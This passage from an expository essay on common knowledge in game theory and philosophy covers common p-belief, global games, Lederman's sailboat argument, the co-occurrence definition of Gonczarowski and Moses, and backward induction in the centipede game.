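*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) uses common p-belief to explain why endless confirmations fail to produce coordination. Liz and Robert each get a payoff of 1 from going to the beach if they meet there in fine weather and −2 otherwise, so each must be at least two-thirds sure that they will meet in fine weather. Suppose that when the weather is fine, Liz's computer sends one message and Robert's sends no reply.

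| What happened | Probability | What Liz sees | What Robert sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather is bad | 0.5 | Bad weather | No message |
| The weather is fine, but the message got lost | 0.05 | Fine weather | No message |
| The weather is fine, and the message arrived | 0.45 | Fine weather | A message |

When the message arrives, Robert is certain that it did and Liz thinks it 90 percent likely, so its arrival is 0.9-evident. Both are also certain that the weather is fine, which makes the fine weather common 0.9-belief, and 0.9 is more than the two-thirds they need. Liz can go whenever the weather is fine, and Robert can go if he gets the message. This plan is an equilibrium as long as the message gets lost no more than one time in three.

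Now let the computers confirm every message, as in Rubinstein's game. Suppose there were a p-evident event F, with p at least one half, during which both players gave fine weather a probability of at least p. The possible outcomes, in order, are bad weather, then fine weather with no message delivered, with one delivered, with two, and so on. One of these outcomes must be the first that belongs to F.

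1. It can't be bad weather, because Liz would know that the weather was bad.
2. In every other outcome, one of the players can't tell it from the outcome just before it. If no message arrived, this is Robert. Otherwise it is whoever sent the last message that arrived.
3. That player thinks the earlier outcome more likely, by 10 to 1 if no message arrived and by 10 to 9 otherwise.
4. The earlier outcome doesn't belong to F, so the player gives F a probability of less than one half. F is therefore not p-evident after all.

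The fine weather never becomes common belief, even at the level of one half, no matter how many messages arrive. With a single message, Liz doesn't know that Robert knows about the weather, so the fine weather is mutual knowledge of order 1 at most, but they can still meet on 90 percent of fine days. With confirmations, they can reach mutual knowledge of order 33 and still stay at home.

Morris and Shin think the generals would be "exceptionally foolish" to coordinate by endless confirmation. But people can't always choose how they learn things, and the problem isn't limited to two players with unusual computers. In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2000) found that coordination can still fail when the timing of messages is more realistic, or when several people meet publicly but never all at once.

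### When an equilibrium survives

Monderer and Samet's theorem applies to any game with finitely many players and actions. Suppose the game with commonly known payoffs has a strict equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviated alone would do worse. Then, for some p below 1, the players can still follow this equilibrium whenever it is common p-belief that these are the payoffs. If the payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief for p close to 1, the game with uncertain payoffs has an equilibrium in which the players almost always act as they would under common knowledge. *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) gives a short proof.

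1. A player who would strictly lose by changing her action when she is certain of the others would also lose when she is nearly certain. There is therefore a p below 1 at which doing her part is still best. For going to the beach, it is 2/3.
2. Let each player do her part whenever she thinks it at least p likely that the payoffs are common p-belief.
3. An event's being common p-belief is itself p-evident. When it holds, every player therefore thinks it at least p likely that it holds, and does her part.
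4. Each player who does her part thus thinks it at least p likely that the others will do theirs, so she has no reason to change.
5. In all other cases, let the players choose best replies to one another. This doesn't disturb step 4, which holds whatever they do in those cases.

In the beach game, common 2/3-belief is also necessary. Suppose that in some equilibrium both players sometimes go. Whenever they do, each must think it at least two-thirds likely that the weather is fine and the other is going. The event that both go is therefore 2/3-evident, and whenever both go, they have common 2/3-belief that the weather is fine. If each player lost 10 instead of 2 on a wasted trip, they would need common 10/11-belief, and a single message would be enough only if it got lost no more than one time in 11.

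The theorem guarantees that the equilibrium exists, not that the players will choose it. Both always staying at home remains an equilibrium too.

How easily players reach common p-belief depends on whether p is above or below one half. Suppose bad weather has a probability of only 1 percent and the computers lose messages less often than that. Endless confirmations still prevent common belief at one half or above, but they can't prevent it below one half. For p below one half, Morris and Shin cite a result of Kajii and Morris that if players start from the same probabilities, an event with probability 1 − d is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − d(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

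This explains why a team does better. If both players lose 2 when only one of them goes, each needs to be only 2/5 sure that the other will go. With a 1 percent chance of bad weather, the fine weather is common 2/5-belief at least 97 percent of the time, whatever messages the players exchange, so there is an equilibrium in which they both go at least that often.

### When more information does harm

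Morris's 1999 paper gives a starker example of extra information reducing common belief. Two people know only that an event has a 99 percent chance of happening and can learn nothing more, so the event is always common 0.99-belief. If each gets information with the same structure as the screens in the mail game, the event is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more.

He calls an event weak common p-belief if it would be common p-belief if people ignored some of what they know. In the mail game with confirmations, Liz could look only at the weather, and Robert only at whether he had received any message. They would then be back in the game with one message, so the fine weather is weak common 0.9-belief whenever her first message arrives. This doesn't help them, because Liz has a good reason to stay at home when she sees that she has had no reply, and Robert knows that.

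*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) develops a related measure. Roughly, a statement is close to common knowledge on an event if each person can almost tell when the event happens, and the statement is almost always true when it does. By this measure, Liz and Robert are close to common knowledge of the fine weather even with endless confirmations. Liz can tell exactly when it is fine, and Robert is right on nine fine days out of ten if he goes by whether he has received a message. Pawlowitsch and colleagues prove that if two people are this close to common knowledge of each other's probabilities for an event, those probabilities can't be very different. The measure is useful for studying disagreement, but we can't use it to predict whether players will coordinate, since Liz and Robert still stay at home.

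### Too many places to meet

Monderer and Samet's theorem requires a finite number of actions, and Morris and Shin show what can go wrong without this condition. Suppose Liz and Robert can meet anywhere along a promenade, with an open-air bar at one end (point 0) and a restaurant at the other (point 1). Both want to meet at the bar in dry weather and at the restaurant in wet weather. Each loses the square of the distance between them, so each does best to stand at the average of the places where the other might be. Liz sees the weather. Robert has only a forecast, which is right nine times out of ten, whichever weather it predicts.

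Suppose Robert plans to go to 0 if the forecast is dry and to 1, the restaurant, if it is wet. In dry weather, Liz thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he is at the restaurant, so she stands at 0.1. In wet weather she stands at 0.9. Robert's best replies are then 0.18 and 0.82. Each adjustment shrinks the gap between their dry and wet positions by a fifth, so in any equilibrium they go to the same spot whatever the weather. A better forecast slows the shrinking but doesn't stop it. Morris and Shin report that Shin and Williamson proved that, in general, when people choose from a continuum, a convention can depend only on events that are common knowledge whenever they happen.

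The result relies on players being able to make very small adjustments. If Liz and Robert could meet only at benches a quarter of the promenade apart, the bench nearest to 0.1 would be the one at the bar, and their original plan would work.

### Global games

In 1993, the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found that an ordinary kind of uncertainty can have the same effect as endless confirmations, using models they called global games. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through Carlsson and van Damme's main example, in which two players each decide whether to invest. Investing pays t if both invest and t − 1 if only one does, while staying out pays 0. If t is common knowledge, both should invest when it is above 1 and neither should when it is below 0. Between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are equilibria.

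Now suppose the players don't know t. Each gets a private signal equal to t plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Beforehand, every value of t is equally likely. A player whose signal is x expects t to be x, so investing is worth x minus the probability that the other player stays out. She thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower than her own. We can eliminate strategies in rounds, as in the café game. The figures below are for σ = 0.1.

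1. A player whose signal is below 0 stays out, because investing would lose money on average even if the other player were sure to invest.
2. A player whose signal is exactly 0 thinks there is an even chance that the other's is below 0. Investing is worth at most −1/2 to her, so she stays out too. The same reasoning covers signals a little above 0, up to about 0.15. At that point, the signal equals the probability that the other player's signal is below 0.
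3. Both players now know that the other stays out below 0.15. This rules out investing up to about 0.25, and further rounds rule it out up to 0.31, 0.36 and so on.
4. The process can stop only at a signal k that leaves a player indifferent when the other stays out below k. She thinks there is an even chance that the other's signal is below k, so investing is worth k − 1/2. This is zero only if k = 1/2.
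5. The same reasoning works from the top. Players invest above 1, then above 0.85, 0.75, 0.69, 0.64 and so on down to 1/2.

In general, if players stay out below k, the next round raises that cutoff to the signal x that solves x = Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)), where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. Smaller errors mean more rounds, but players still end up investing above 1/2 and staying out below it. If t is 0.4 and the errors are tiny, both players are almost certain that investing together would pay each about 0.4, yet both stay out.

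Common p-belief helps explain the cut-off. To invest, a player with a signal of x needs to be at least 1 − x sure that the other player will invest. But a player whose signal is just above k can be only about half sure that the other player's signal is also above k. That is enough if k is at least 1/2, but not if k is lower.

The result extends to a large population in which the payoff from investing is t − 1 plus the proportion of people who invest. A player at the cut-off considers every proportion equally likely. Morris and Shin point out that people can find the answer by assuming that every proportion is equally likely and choosing the best reply, without reasoning through all the rounds.

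In 1998, Morris and Shin applied global games to currency attacks, where speculators gain by selling only if enough others sell. Under common knowledge, beliefs alone could determine whether an attack happened. With private signals, economists can predict how the outcome depends on the state of the economy. The paper led to a large applied literature, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. In *Multiple equilibria?*, a guide for Germany's central bank, Anand and König (2026) recommend using global games to judge when liquidity support or disclosure rules would make the financial system more stable.

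### Public information

The cut-off of 1/2 depends on the players having only private signals. Suppose everyone also sees a public signal y, whose error has a standard deviation of τ. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin show that there is a single equilibrium for every y only if

(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

The more precise the public signal is, the more precise the private signals must be relative to it. If the public signal has a standard deviation of 0.1, the private signals' standard deviation must be below about 0.035, and if the public signal's falls to 0.01, that limit falls to about 0.00035.

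When public information is too precise, several equilibria return. Suppose both kinds of signal have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the public signal is 0.5. Players know that most people's estimates of t are close to 0.5. If others invest unless their estimates are almost 0, a player can be confident that they will invest, and should too. If others invest only when their estimates are almost 1, she can be confident that they will stay out, and should too.

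Public news can matter a lot even when the equilibrium is unique. Suppose the public signal is 1/3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the private signals have a standard deviation of 0.02. A player then gives her private signal 96 percent of the weight when estimating t. But Morris and Shin's formula gives a cut-off of about 0.70 instead of 0.5, because each player expects the other to be slightly more pessimistic than she is. Morris and Shin suggest this could explain why financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements that contain little news.

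The difficulty in applying global games is knowing which kind of information dominates. Morris and Shin (2007), in slides for a talk titled *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, acknowledged the criticism that market prices are public signals and so can bring back multiple equilibria. In a later paper with the same title, Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016) stated the theory without specifying any signals. They ask how likely each player thinks it is that her own payoff parameter is higher than her opponent's. If the players have close to common certainty of these probabilities, only one action is rationalizable. In Carlsson and van Damme's example, the probability is always one half, and the players have common knowledge of this even though they lack common knowledge of t.

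*Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) generalises the point about public signals. It proves that, for a class of coordination games, making players' information more similar, in a precise sense, is equivalent to enlarging the set of cut-off equilibria.

### Neighbours on a line and on a grid

Players may fail to coordinate even when they share most of their information. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) studies a network in which each person wants to take a risk only if conditions are good and all her neighbours take it too. Each person gets one weak signal about conditions and also sees the signals of everyone within some distance.

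Suppose people stand in an endless line, each signal is right 60 percent of the time, and each person sees the signals of the 100 people on either side. Everyone is almost certain whether conditions are good, and neighbours see the same signals except for one at each end. But if the payoffs are 1 and −2, as in the beach game, nobody ever takes the risk.

Someone who sees only bad signals holds back. Her neighbour sees all but one of the same signals, and thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance that the one he can't see is bad. He is therefore at most 60 percent sure that she will take the risk, less than the two-thirds he needs, so he holds back too. The next person has the same worry about him, and so on down the line. The argument applies even to a person who sees only good signals, because someone 201 places along the line sees none of the same signals and might see only bad ones.

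On a two-dimensional grid, a person who sees everyone within 100 steps has neighbours who each see 201 signals that she doesn't. Having so many helps her, because she can predict their average even though she can't predict any one of them. Rospuskova and colleagues prove that if people see far enough on a grid, there is an equilibrium in which they almost always take the risk when conditions are good. This holds for any level of confidence they need, short of certainty. In this equilibrium, each person takes the risk only if she sees plenty of good signals, both in total and in every sizeable area where her view overlaps with others' views.

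### Weinstein and Yildiz's objection

Global games select one equilibrium by adding a particular kind of doubt. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, proved that a different doubt could have selected any other rationalizable action. Whenever a player has several rationalizable actions, a very slight change in her beliefs can make any one of them the only rationalizable action. The change is slight in that her low-order beliefs hardly change, though her beliefs at very high orders may change completely.

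Suppose t is 0.6 in the investment game, a value at which Carlsson and van Damme's players would invest if their signals were accurate enough. Now suppose the players come from a chain of possible players with different beliefs. The first believes that t is negative and stays out. The second knows that t is 0.6 but thinks it 70 percent likely that she is facing the first. Investing is worth at most 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 to her, so she stays out. Each later player also knows that t is 0.6 but is 70 percent sure of facing the player before her, so she stays out for the same reason. Two players a million steps along the chain have mutual knowledge to an enormous order that t is 0.6, but staying out is still their only rationalizable action. If the first player had believed that t was 2, she would have invested whatever she expected the other player to do. The second would then have expected at least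 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 from investing, and the whole chain would have invested.

An economist who knows only the first few orders of people's beliefs can't tell these chains apart. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a prediction survives small mistakes about beliefs only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy. A theory that picks out one equilibrium therefore adds no predictions that survive such mistakes, and rationalizability alone predicts very little in coordination games.

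The result requires a rich set of possible payoffs. Penta (2013) objects that this means dropping every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs, which is unnecessarily demanding in many settings. For example, two people choosing a floor in a department store may have no reason to consider the possibility that the other would go to the third floor no matter what. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, works out the conditions under which the theorem holds in games where players move over time.

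The theorem doesn't conflict with Monderer and Samet's either, because the two use different standards of closeness. Players far along the first chain have the same beliefs as under common knowledge for a million orders, but t = 0.6 is not common p-belief among them for any p above 0.3, and they would need p to be at least 0.4 to invest. An economist with grounds for thinking that the payoffs are common p-belief at a high enough level can conclude that both players investing remains a possible equilibrium, whatever happens at the millionth order. A public event can provide those grounds if nearly everyone notices it and expects nearly everyone else to notice it, but asking people what they think others think can't, however many times they are asked.

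## Can real people have common knowledge at all?

A public event can give people common knowledge only if human minds can hold it. The psychologist Herbert Clark thought they could not, because infinitely many beliefs would require "an infinitely large mental capacity".

Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, finds this objection weak, although he doubts on other grounds that people have common knowledge. He points out that he knows there is not exactly one unicorn, not exactly two, and so on for every number. He has never thought about most of these facts, but they all follow from there being no unicorns. A defender of common knowledge similarly needs a single source from which every order of knowledge follows.

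Thomason points out why this is harder for knowledge about other people. Suppose Ann tells Bob that she will be home this afternoon. To know that Bob knows this, Ann has to assume that he heard and understood her. To know that Ann knows he knows, Bob has to assume that she knows he heard and understood. Each further level of knowledge can depend on new evidence, so Ann and Bob could have knowledge up to any level and lack it at the next.

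### Lewis's public event

Lewis's solution was to derive every order from one public event and a few conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden's 2003 reconstruction of his argument. The reconstruction is about what people have reason to believe, meaning what follows from reasoning they accept, whether or not they have gone through it. One thing "indicates" another to a person if having reason to believe the first would give her reason to believe the second. For example, wet umbrellas indicate rain to most people.

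Suppose a loudspeaker announces to Liz and Robert that the coffee bar is open. Lewis's argument needs four conditions:

- **It is noticeable.** If the announcement happens, both have reason to believe that it happened.
- **It is public.** It indicates to each of them that both have reason to believe it happened.
- **It is informative.** It indicates to each of them that the bar is open.
- **They reason alike.** If it indicates something to one of them, that person has reason to believe that it indicates the same thing to both.

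The orders then follow one after another.

1. The announcement happens, so both have reason to believe that it did. Since it indicates to each of them that the bar is open, both have reason to believe that too.
2. Liz has reason to believe that the announcement indicates to Robert, as it does to her, that the bar is open. It also indicates to her that he has reason to believe it happened. Together, these indicate to her that he has reason to believe the bar is open.
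3. The same reasoning works for Robert about Liz, and for each of them about themselves. The announcement therefore indicates to each that both have reason to believe the bar is open.
4. We can now repeat steps 2 and 3 with "both have reason to believe the bar is open" in place of "the bar is open". This adds another order, and we can go on repeating the steps without any new evidence.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth condition, which can easily fail. Suppose the store rings a bell instead of making an announcement. Liz used to work there and knows that the bell means the bar is open, but she has no reason to think that Robert knows this. Both hear the bell, and each can see that the other hears it, but the argument stops at the first order because Liz can't infer that Robert knows the bar is open.

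Lewis's argument also yields only reasons for belief. Nobody has to hold infinitely many beliefs, so the argument avoids Clark's objection, but it leaves open how many of those beliefs people form. Thomason suggests that people form beliefs about one another by default. If Ann supposes something, she also supposes that Bob does, unless there is a sign that something is wrong, such as a puzzled look. She can then conclude, without checking each order of belief, that they both take it for granted, though she may be mistaken.

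### The fixed-point definition

Another way to avoid the endless list is to let common knowledge appear in its own definition. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows both that it is true and that it is common knowledge. If E(x) means that everyone knows x, then common knowledge C of a fact φ satisfies

C = E(φ ∧ C).

In the equation C = E(φ ∧ C), replacing the C on the right with E(φ ∧ C) gives E(φ ∧ E(φ ∧ C)), and further replacements produce all the other orders. Logicians call a solution to such an equation a fixed point. The impossible event is always a solution, because nobody can know something false, so common knowledge is defined as the solution that is true in the most states. In Aumann's example with four quarters of a shopping day, the impossible event is the only solution when φ is the statement that the bar is open. Once the loudspeaker announces the opening,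 common knowledge holds in the three quarters in which the bar is open.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argues that having all the orders is easier for the mind than stopping partway, because someone who believed the first six orders but not the seventh would have to keep in mind a possible situation that differed only at the seventh. In a survey article from the same year, Lederman replies that keeping more possibilities open need not take more effort. For example, he has no idea how many creatures live on other planets, which leaves infinitely many possibilities open without burdening him.

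### Co-presence

In 1981, Clark and Catherine Marshall proposed that the everyday evidence that lets people treat something as common knowledge often comes from co-presence. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, illustrate this with two people who meet in a café. Because they are sitting at the same table, they can conclude that their meeting is common knowledge between them.

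People can also rely on a shared background. Thomason imagines an opera fan from Chicago who starts talking to a stranger, knowing that the stranger is one too. Each can take for granted whatever Chicago opera fans normally know, even though they did not learn it together.

These accounts don't require ordinary people to work through every order. But Lederman argues that nearly all theories of this kind imply that ideal reasoners would have common knowledge in such situations, and that only limited reasoning keeps the rest of us from having it. He thinks this is wrong, and that even ideal reasoners looking at the same object would lack common knowledge of it.

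### The sailboat

Lederman's example is a game show, whose contestants we'll call Liz and Robert. The hosts bring out a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with a boat chosen at random from a collection of various sizes. Each contestant has a button. If the new mast is taller than 100 cm and both press, they win $1,000 each. Otherwise, anyone who pressed pays $100. This time the new mast is 300 cm tall, and the contestants can see the boat and each other's faces.

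It seems obvious that Liz and Robert have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. But people differ slightly in how tall things look to them. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Liz, it might look 299 cm tall to Robert. If it did, then for all he knew, it might look 298 cm tall to her, and so on down.

In the full argument, Lederman supposes, based on a rough figure from perception experiments, that people can tell which of two heights is greater only 80 percent of the time when the heights differ by 3 percent. Being right 80 percent of the time is not enough for knowledge, so Liz can't rule out that the mast looks 3 percent shorter to Robert than to her. The hosts have told both contestants all this, and that they are ideal reasoners.

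1. The mast looks 300 cm tall to Liz. For all she knows, it looks 0.97 × 300 = 291 cm tall to Robert.
2. Liz knows that if it looks 291 cm tall to Robert, then for all he knows, it looks 0.97 × 291 ≈ 282 cm tall to her. So for all she knows, for all he knows, it looks 282 cm tall to her.
3. After 37 such steps, the height is 0.97³⁷ × 300 ≈ 97.2 cm.
4. Someone to whom the mast looks 97.2 cm tall can't rule out that this is its real height. It is therefore not mutual knowledge of order 38 that the mast is taller than 100 cm, so it isn't common knowledge either.

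The argument works even if Liz knows exactly how the mast looks to her, because it relies only on what she doesn't know about Robert. It would also work with a figure smaller than 3 percent, but the chain would be longer.

Lederman extends the argument to things we don't normally measure. If we also allow for small differences in perceived width, curvature and colour, the chain eventually reaches a case in which one contestant sees, instead of a sailboat, a piece of canvas hanging from a pole. Small differences in how people hear sounds can likewise turn an announcement into animal noises. Robert might look slightly greyer and lumpier to Liz than he is, and after enough steps he might look like a rock. Since rocks don't know anything, it would not be common knowledge that Robert knows anything, and he and Liz would have no common knowledge at all.

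Lederman accepts that the sailboat example doesn't prove that real people never have common knowledge, because few people have been taught about perception by game show hosts. But he argues that it undermines the main reason for thinking that they do. It suggests that we are wrong to assume that nothing prevents two people who look at the same thing from reaching every order of knowledge about it.

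### Does it matter for pressing the button?

With these prizes, Liz should press if she thinks there is at least a 1 in 11 chance that Robert will press and the mast is tall enough. She doesn't need knowledge of order 38 for that. There is an equilibrium in which both press whenever the mast looks clearly taller than the toy.

The result changes if they can win only $100 each and stand to lose $1,000. Each must then be at least 10/11 sure of winning before pressing. If all heights are equally likely beforehand, the reasoning from global games applies. Whatever Robert's cut-off for pressing is, when the mast looks exactly that tall to Liz, she is only about half sure that he will press, so her own cut-off must be higher. The same reasoning applies to Robert, so the cut-offs rise without limit. If their rationality is common knowledge, neither will press, however tall the mast is.

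It is hard to believe that two people looking at a mast three times as tall as the toy would hold back. Lederman thinks people predict what others will do based on how others behaved in similar situations, which doesn't require common knowledge.

A defender could claim instead that people have common p-belief. Lederman objects that the theorems showing its importance assume common certainty, for example that everyone is rational. If we allow common certainty about how people's perceptions vary, a similar argument rules out common p-belief that the mast is taller than 100 cm, at least for p above one half.

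### Breaking the chain

Thomason compares the argument to a well-known paradox. A person can't see the difference between two heights that are close enough together. It seems to follow that if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Liz, it also looks slightly shorter, and then shorter still, until it looks any height at all. That is absurd, so we should distrust arguments that use many tiny steps.

The comparison is not quite fair, because every step of Lederman's argument adds another "for all she knows" or "for all he knows". He concludes only that a very high order of knowledge fails, which isn't absurd. Thomason himself gives a version, suggested by a referee, that doesn't rely on tiny differences. Liz and Robert each receive a whole number greater than 1, and both know the two numbers are consecutive. Liz gets 2 and Robert gets 3. Robert thinks she might have 4. If she did, she would think he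 might have 5, and so on. So it is not common knowledge that both numbers are below 1,000. Thomason replies that the players might still come to believe they share some limit, such as 10, because the number is salient or because they jump to a conclusion.

The philosopher Daniel Immerman rejected Lederman's premise about perception in 2021. Sbardolini (2024) summarises the reply in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* as the claim that people sometimes know that something looks a certain way and couldn't look some other way. Suppose the show has only two boats, with masts of 90 cm and 300 cm, and nobody ever misjudges a height by more than a tenth. The taller mast then always looks at least 270 cm tall, and the shorter one never looks taller than 99 cm. If the mast looks 270 cm tall to Liz, she knows that it doesn't look 262 cm tall to Robert, so the chain can't continue below 270 cm.

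This works only if the gap is common knowledge. The hosts could announce that there are only two boats and that nobody makes larger mistakes, but Lederman would ask how the announcement became common knowledge, since people also differ in how they hear things. He accepts that what people remember or have heard from others can rule out some possibilities that sight alone leaves open. But he thinks it plausible that some small variation remains even when we count everything people know.

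Sbardolini makes a different objection, that Immerman's reply deals only with perception. Aumann proved that people who start from the same probabilities can't have common knowledge that they now disagree about how likely something is. But such a disagreement could surely be public, so here too something can be public without being common knowledge.

### Common knowledge for ideal people

Sbardolini's own solution is that ordinary people don't have common knowledge but ideally rational people do. If a mast looks 300 cm tall to one ideally rational person, she knows that it doesn't look 291 cm tall to another. On this view, economists and linguists can go on using common knowledge because their theories are about ideally rational people.

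In Sbardolini's view, models with common knowledge can show how coordination is possible, but not how people actually manage it. Physicists can treat a smooth table as frictionless because the less friction there is, the better their predictions become. Sbardolini argues that common knowledge is different, because in the mail game the players come no closer to meeting as their order of mutual knowledge rises. Assuming common knowledge is more like explaining boiling by treating the water in a pot as if it had infinitely many molecules.

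This argument measures closeness to common knowledge by counting orders. If we measure it by common p-belief instead, Monderer and Samet's theorem shows that players who are close enough to common knowledge can behave almost as if they had it, so the comparison with friction may be better than Sbardolini allows. The solution also concedes most of what Lederman wanted to show. Ordinary people coordinate all the time, and if they do so without common knowledge, we need another explanation of how they do it.

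### One second or two

Halpern and Moses discovered another obstacle, which arises even if messages never get lost and everyone understands them. Suppose Liz texts Robert that the bar is open. The text takes either one or two seconds to arrive, and it doesn't show when she sent it.

After two seconds, Liz knows that Robert has the text, but it might have arrived only at that moment. Robert would then think that she might have sent it just one second earlier, too recently for her to know that he had it. So Liz doesn't know that Robert knows that she knows he has it. One second later she does, but the same doubt applies two levels higher. After a minute, the chain that begins "Liz knows that Robert knows" contains the word "knows" 118 times, and it keeps growing without ever becoming infinite.

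Gonczarowski and Moses give a short proof that the text never becomes common knowledge. As in the two generals problem, the proof relies on people having to gain common knowledge at the same moment.

1. Suppose that the text takes one second and both watches are right. Suppose also that the text becomes common knowledge at exactly noon, and not a second earlier.
2. Now imagine that Liz sends the text at the same time, but it takes two seconds and Robert's watch is one second slow.
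3. Liz can't tell these two cases apart, so at noon in the second case she also knows that the text is common knowledge.
4. Robert can't tell the cases apart either, except that everything happens to him one second later in the second. At noon in the second case, he knows only what he knew one second before noon in the first. He therefore doesn't know that the text is common knowledge.
5. At noon in the second case, Liz has common knowledge and Robert doesn't, which is impossible.

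Sending replies doesn't help if they are equally unpredictable, and neither does shortening the delays, as long as some uncertainty remains. If the text showed when Liz sent it, and it was common knowledge that their watches agreed perfectly, the text would become common knowledge two seconds after the time shown. But Gonczarowski and Moses point out that real events are never perfectly simultaneous. People on a video call hear each other after slightly unpredictable delays. Even when two people look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal, their nerves take a short and uncertain time to register it. By the standard definition, neither what people say on the call nor the deal becomes common knowledge.

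### Sending and receiving

Gonczarowski and Moses think the problem is the definition, which asks what both people know at the same moment. They propose tying each person's knowledge to an event in that person's own life. The news about the bar is common knowledge "between Liz as she sends the text and Robert as he receives it" if Liz, as she sends it, knows that Robert will know the bar is open when he receives it, that he will then know that she knew this when she sent it, and so on. When nobody's knowledge changes over time, their definition is equivalent to the standard one.

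They prove that this kind of common knowledge depends on whether the two events are co-occurring, meaning that in every possible case either both happen at some time or neither does. Liz's sending and Robert's receiving are co-occurring because the text always arrives. When Liz sends the text, she knows that she is sending it, and when Robert receives it, he knows that she sent it. Since this is true in every possible case, each also knows at their own event that the other knows it at theirs, and the higher orders of knowledge follow in the same way. If Liz would send the text only when the bar was open, it is also common knowledge in this sense that the bar is open. If one event could happen without the other, this kind of common knowledge would fail.

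The definition works for long delays too. In an example from Gonczarowski and Moses, a carrier pigeon takes seven to eight hours to deliver a note. If pigeons always arrive, the note is common knowledge between the sender as she releases the bird and the receiver as it lands. The definition also makes the meeting in the café common knowledge, even if the two people don't notice each other at exactly the same moment. People who have this kind of common knowledge of each other's probabilities can't disagree, as in Aumann's theorem.

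The new definition also identifies when people can act together. Suppose two generals want to attack at sundown, and each must start preparing at least an hour before. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are good and sends a messenger, who always arrives but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. If they waited for common knowledge in the standard sense, they would miss sundown. But the first can safely start preparing as she sends the messenger, and the second as he receives the message. Gonczarowski and Moses study a family of such games in which a failed attack is infinitely bad. They prove that an equilibrium with some chance of a successful attack exists exactly when the generals can gain common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are good and that both can act in time.

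Sometimes this requires a reply. In one of their games, the first general's message may arrive too late for the second general to act on it, but his replies arrive quickly and never get lost. The first general attacks only if his reply confirms that her message arrived early enough. He doesn't need further confirmation, because he knows his reply will reach her before her deadline.

Lederman's argument still applies under the new definition, which removes doubts about when people learn something but not about what they learn. In the sailboat example, Liz may know that Robert looks at the mast at some point, but she doesn't know exactly how tall it looks to him.

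Messages in the mail game can get lost, so Liz's computer may send one that Robert's never receives. Sending and receiving are therefore not co-occurring, and the fine weather isn't common knowledge even in the new sense. Gonczarowski and Moses consider this the right result. They argue that people on a video call can act as if they had common knowledge, but players in the mail game can't.

In 2023, Meir Friedenberg and Joseph Halpern proposed a weaker notion that does apply to the mail game. Roughly, if and when Liz acts, she believes that if and when Robert acts, he believes that if and when she acts, she believes, and so on. It describes people who are already following a shared plan. But it doesn't cover what Robert believes if he stays at home, so Liz can't use it to be sure that he will be at the beach.

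## Can players know too much to reason backwards through a game?

Players who take turns can see each other's earlier moves, and a move can contradict what one player thought they knew about the other. Bicchieri's paradox about players who know too much starts from this possibility.

### The centipede game

The economist Rosenthal introduced the standard example in 1981. Brandenburger (2001), in *The Power of Paradox*, tells it as a story about coins. Liz has two stacks, worth $2 and $1. She can stop the game by taking the larger stack and leaving Robert the smaller one, or she can pass both stacks to him. Robert then has the same choice, and so on. An umpire adds $2 to the larger stack after the first pass, to the smaller stack after the second, and continues to alternate. If nobody has stopped after four moves, Liz takes the larger stack.

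| The game stops at | Who stops it | Liz gets | Robert gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | Liz | 2 | 1 |
| Move 2 | Robert | 1 | 4 |
| Move 3 | Liz | 4 | 3 |
| Move 4 | Robert | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | – | 6 | 5 |

Backward induction starts with the last move. At move 4, Robert gets 6 by stopping and 5 by passing, so he stops. At move 3, Liz therefore gets 4 by stopping and 3 by passing, so she stops too. At move 2, Robert gets 4 by stopping and 3 by passing, so he stops. At move 1, Liz gets 2 by stopping and 1 by passing, so she stops immediately.

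They end up with 2 and 1, although both would have got more if the game had lasted until move 3 or beyond. People in experiments usually don't stop at the first move, and many theorists doubt that rational players must do so.

### What each player has to know

The earlier a player moves, the more she has to know about the other's knowledge.

| Move | Who moves | What the player must know about later moves |
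|---|---|---|
| 4 | Robert | Nothing |
| 3 | Liz | Robert will be rational at move 4 |
| 2 | Robert | Liz will be rational at move 3, and will know that he will be rational at move 4 |
| 1 | Liz | Robert will be rational at move 2, and will know that she will be rational at move 3 and that she will then know that he will be rational at move 4 |

Each player must also know the payoffs and know that the later movers will know them. In a game with 100 moves, the first player would need a chain of 99 "knows".

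Bicchieri generalised this to all games in which players move in turn and can see every earlier move. She proved in 1993 that players follow backward induction if two conditions hold at every move:

- The player who moves is rational, knows that she is, and knows the game.
- She knows what the next player to move will know.

Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022) give the proof in *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, building from short games to long ones. If only one move remains, a rational player who knows the payoffs makes the best choice, as backward induction requires. Suppose the conditions guarantee backward induction in every game with up to three moves. In a game with four, the first player knows that the conditions hold in whatever shorter game follows her move, so she knows how it will end and chooses the move that leads to the best result for her. The same reasoning extends the result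 to five moves, and so on.

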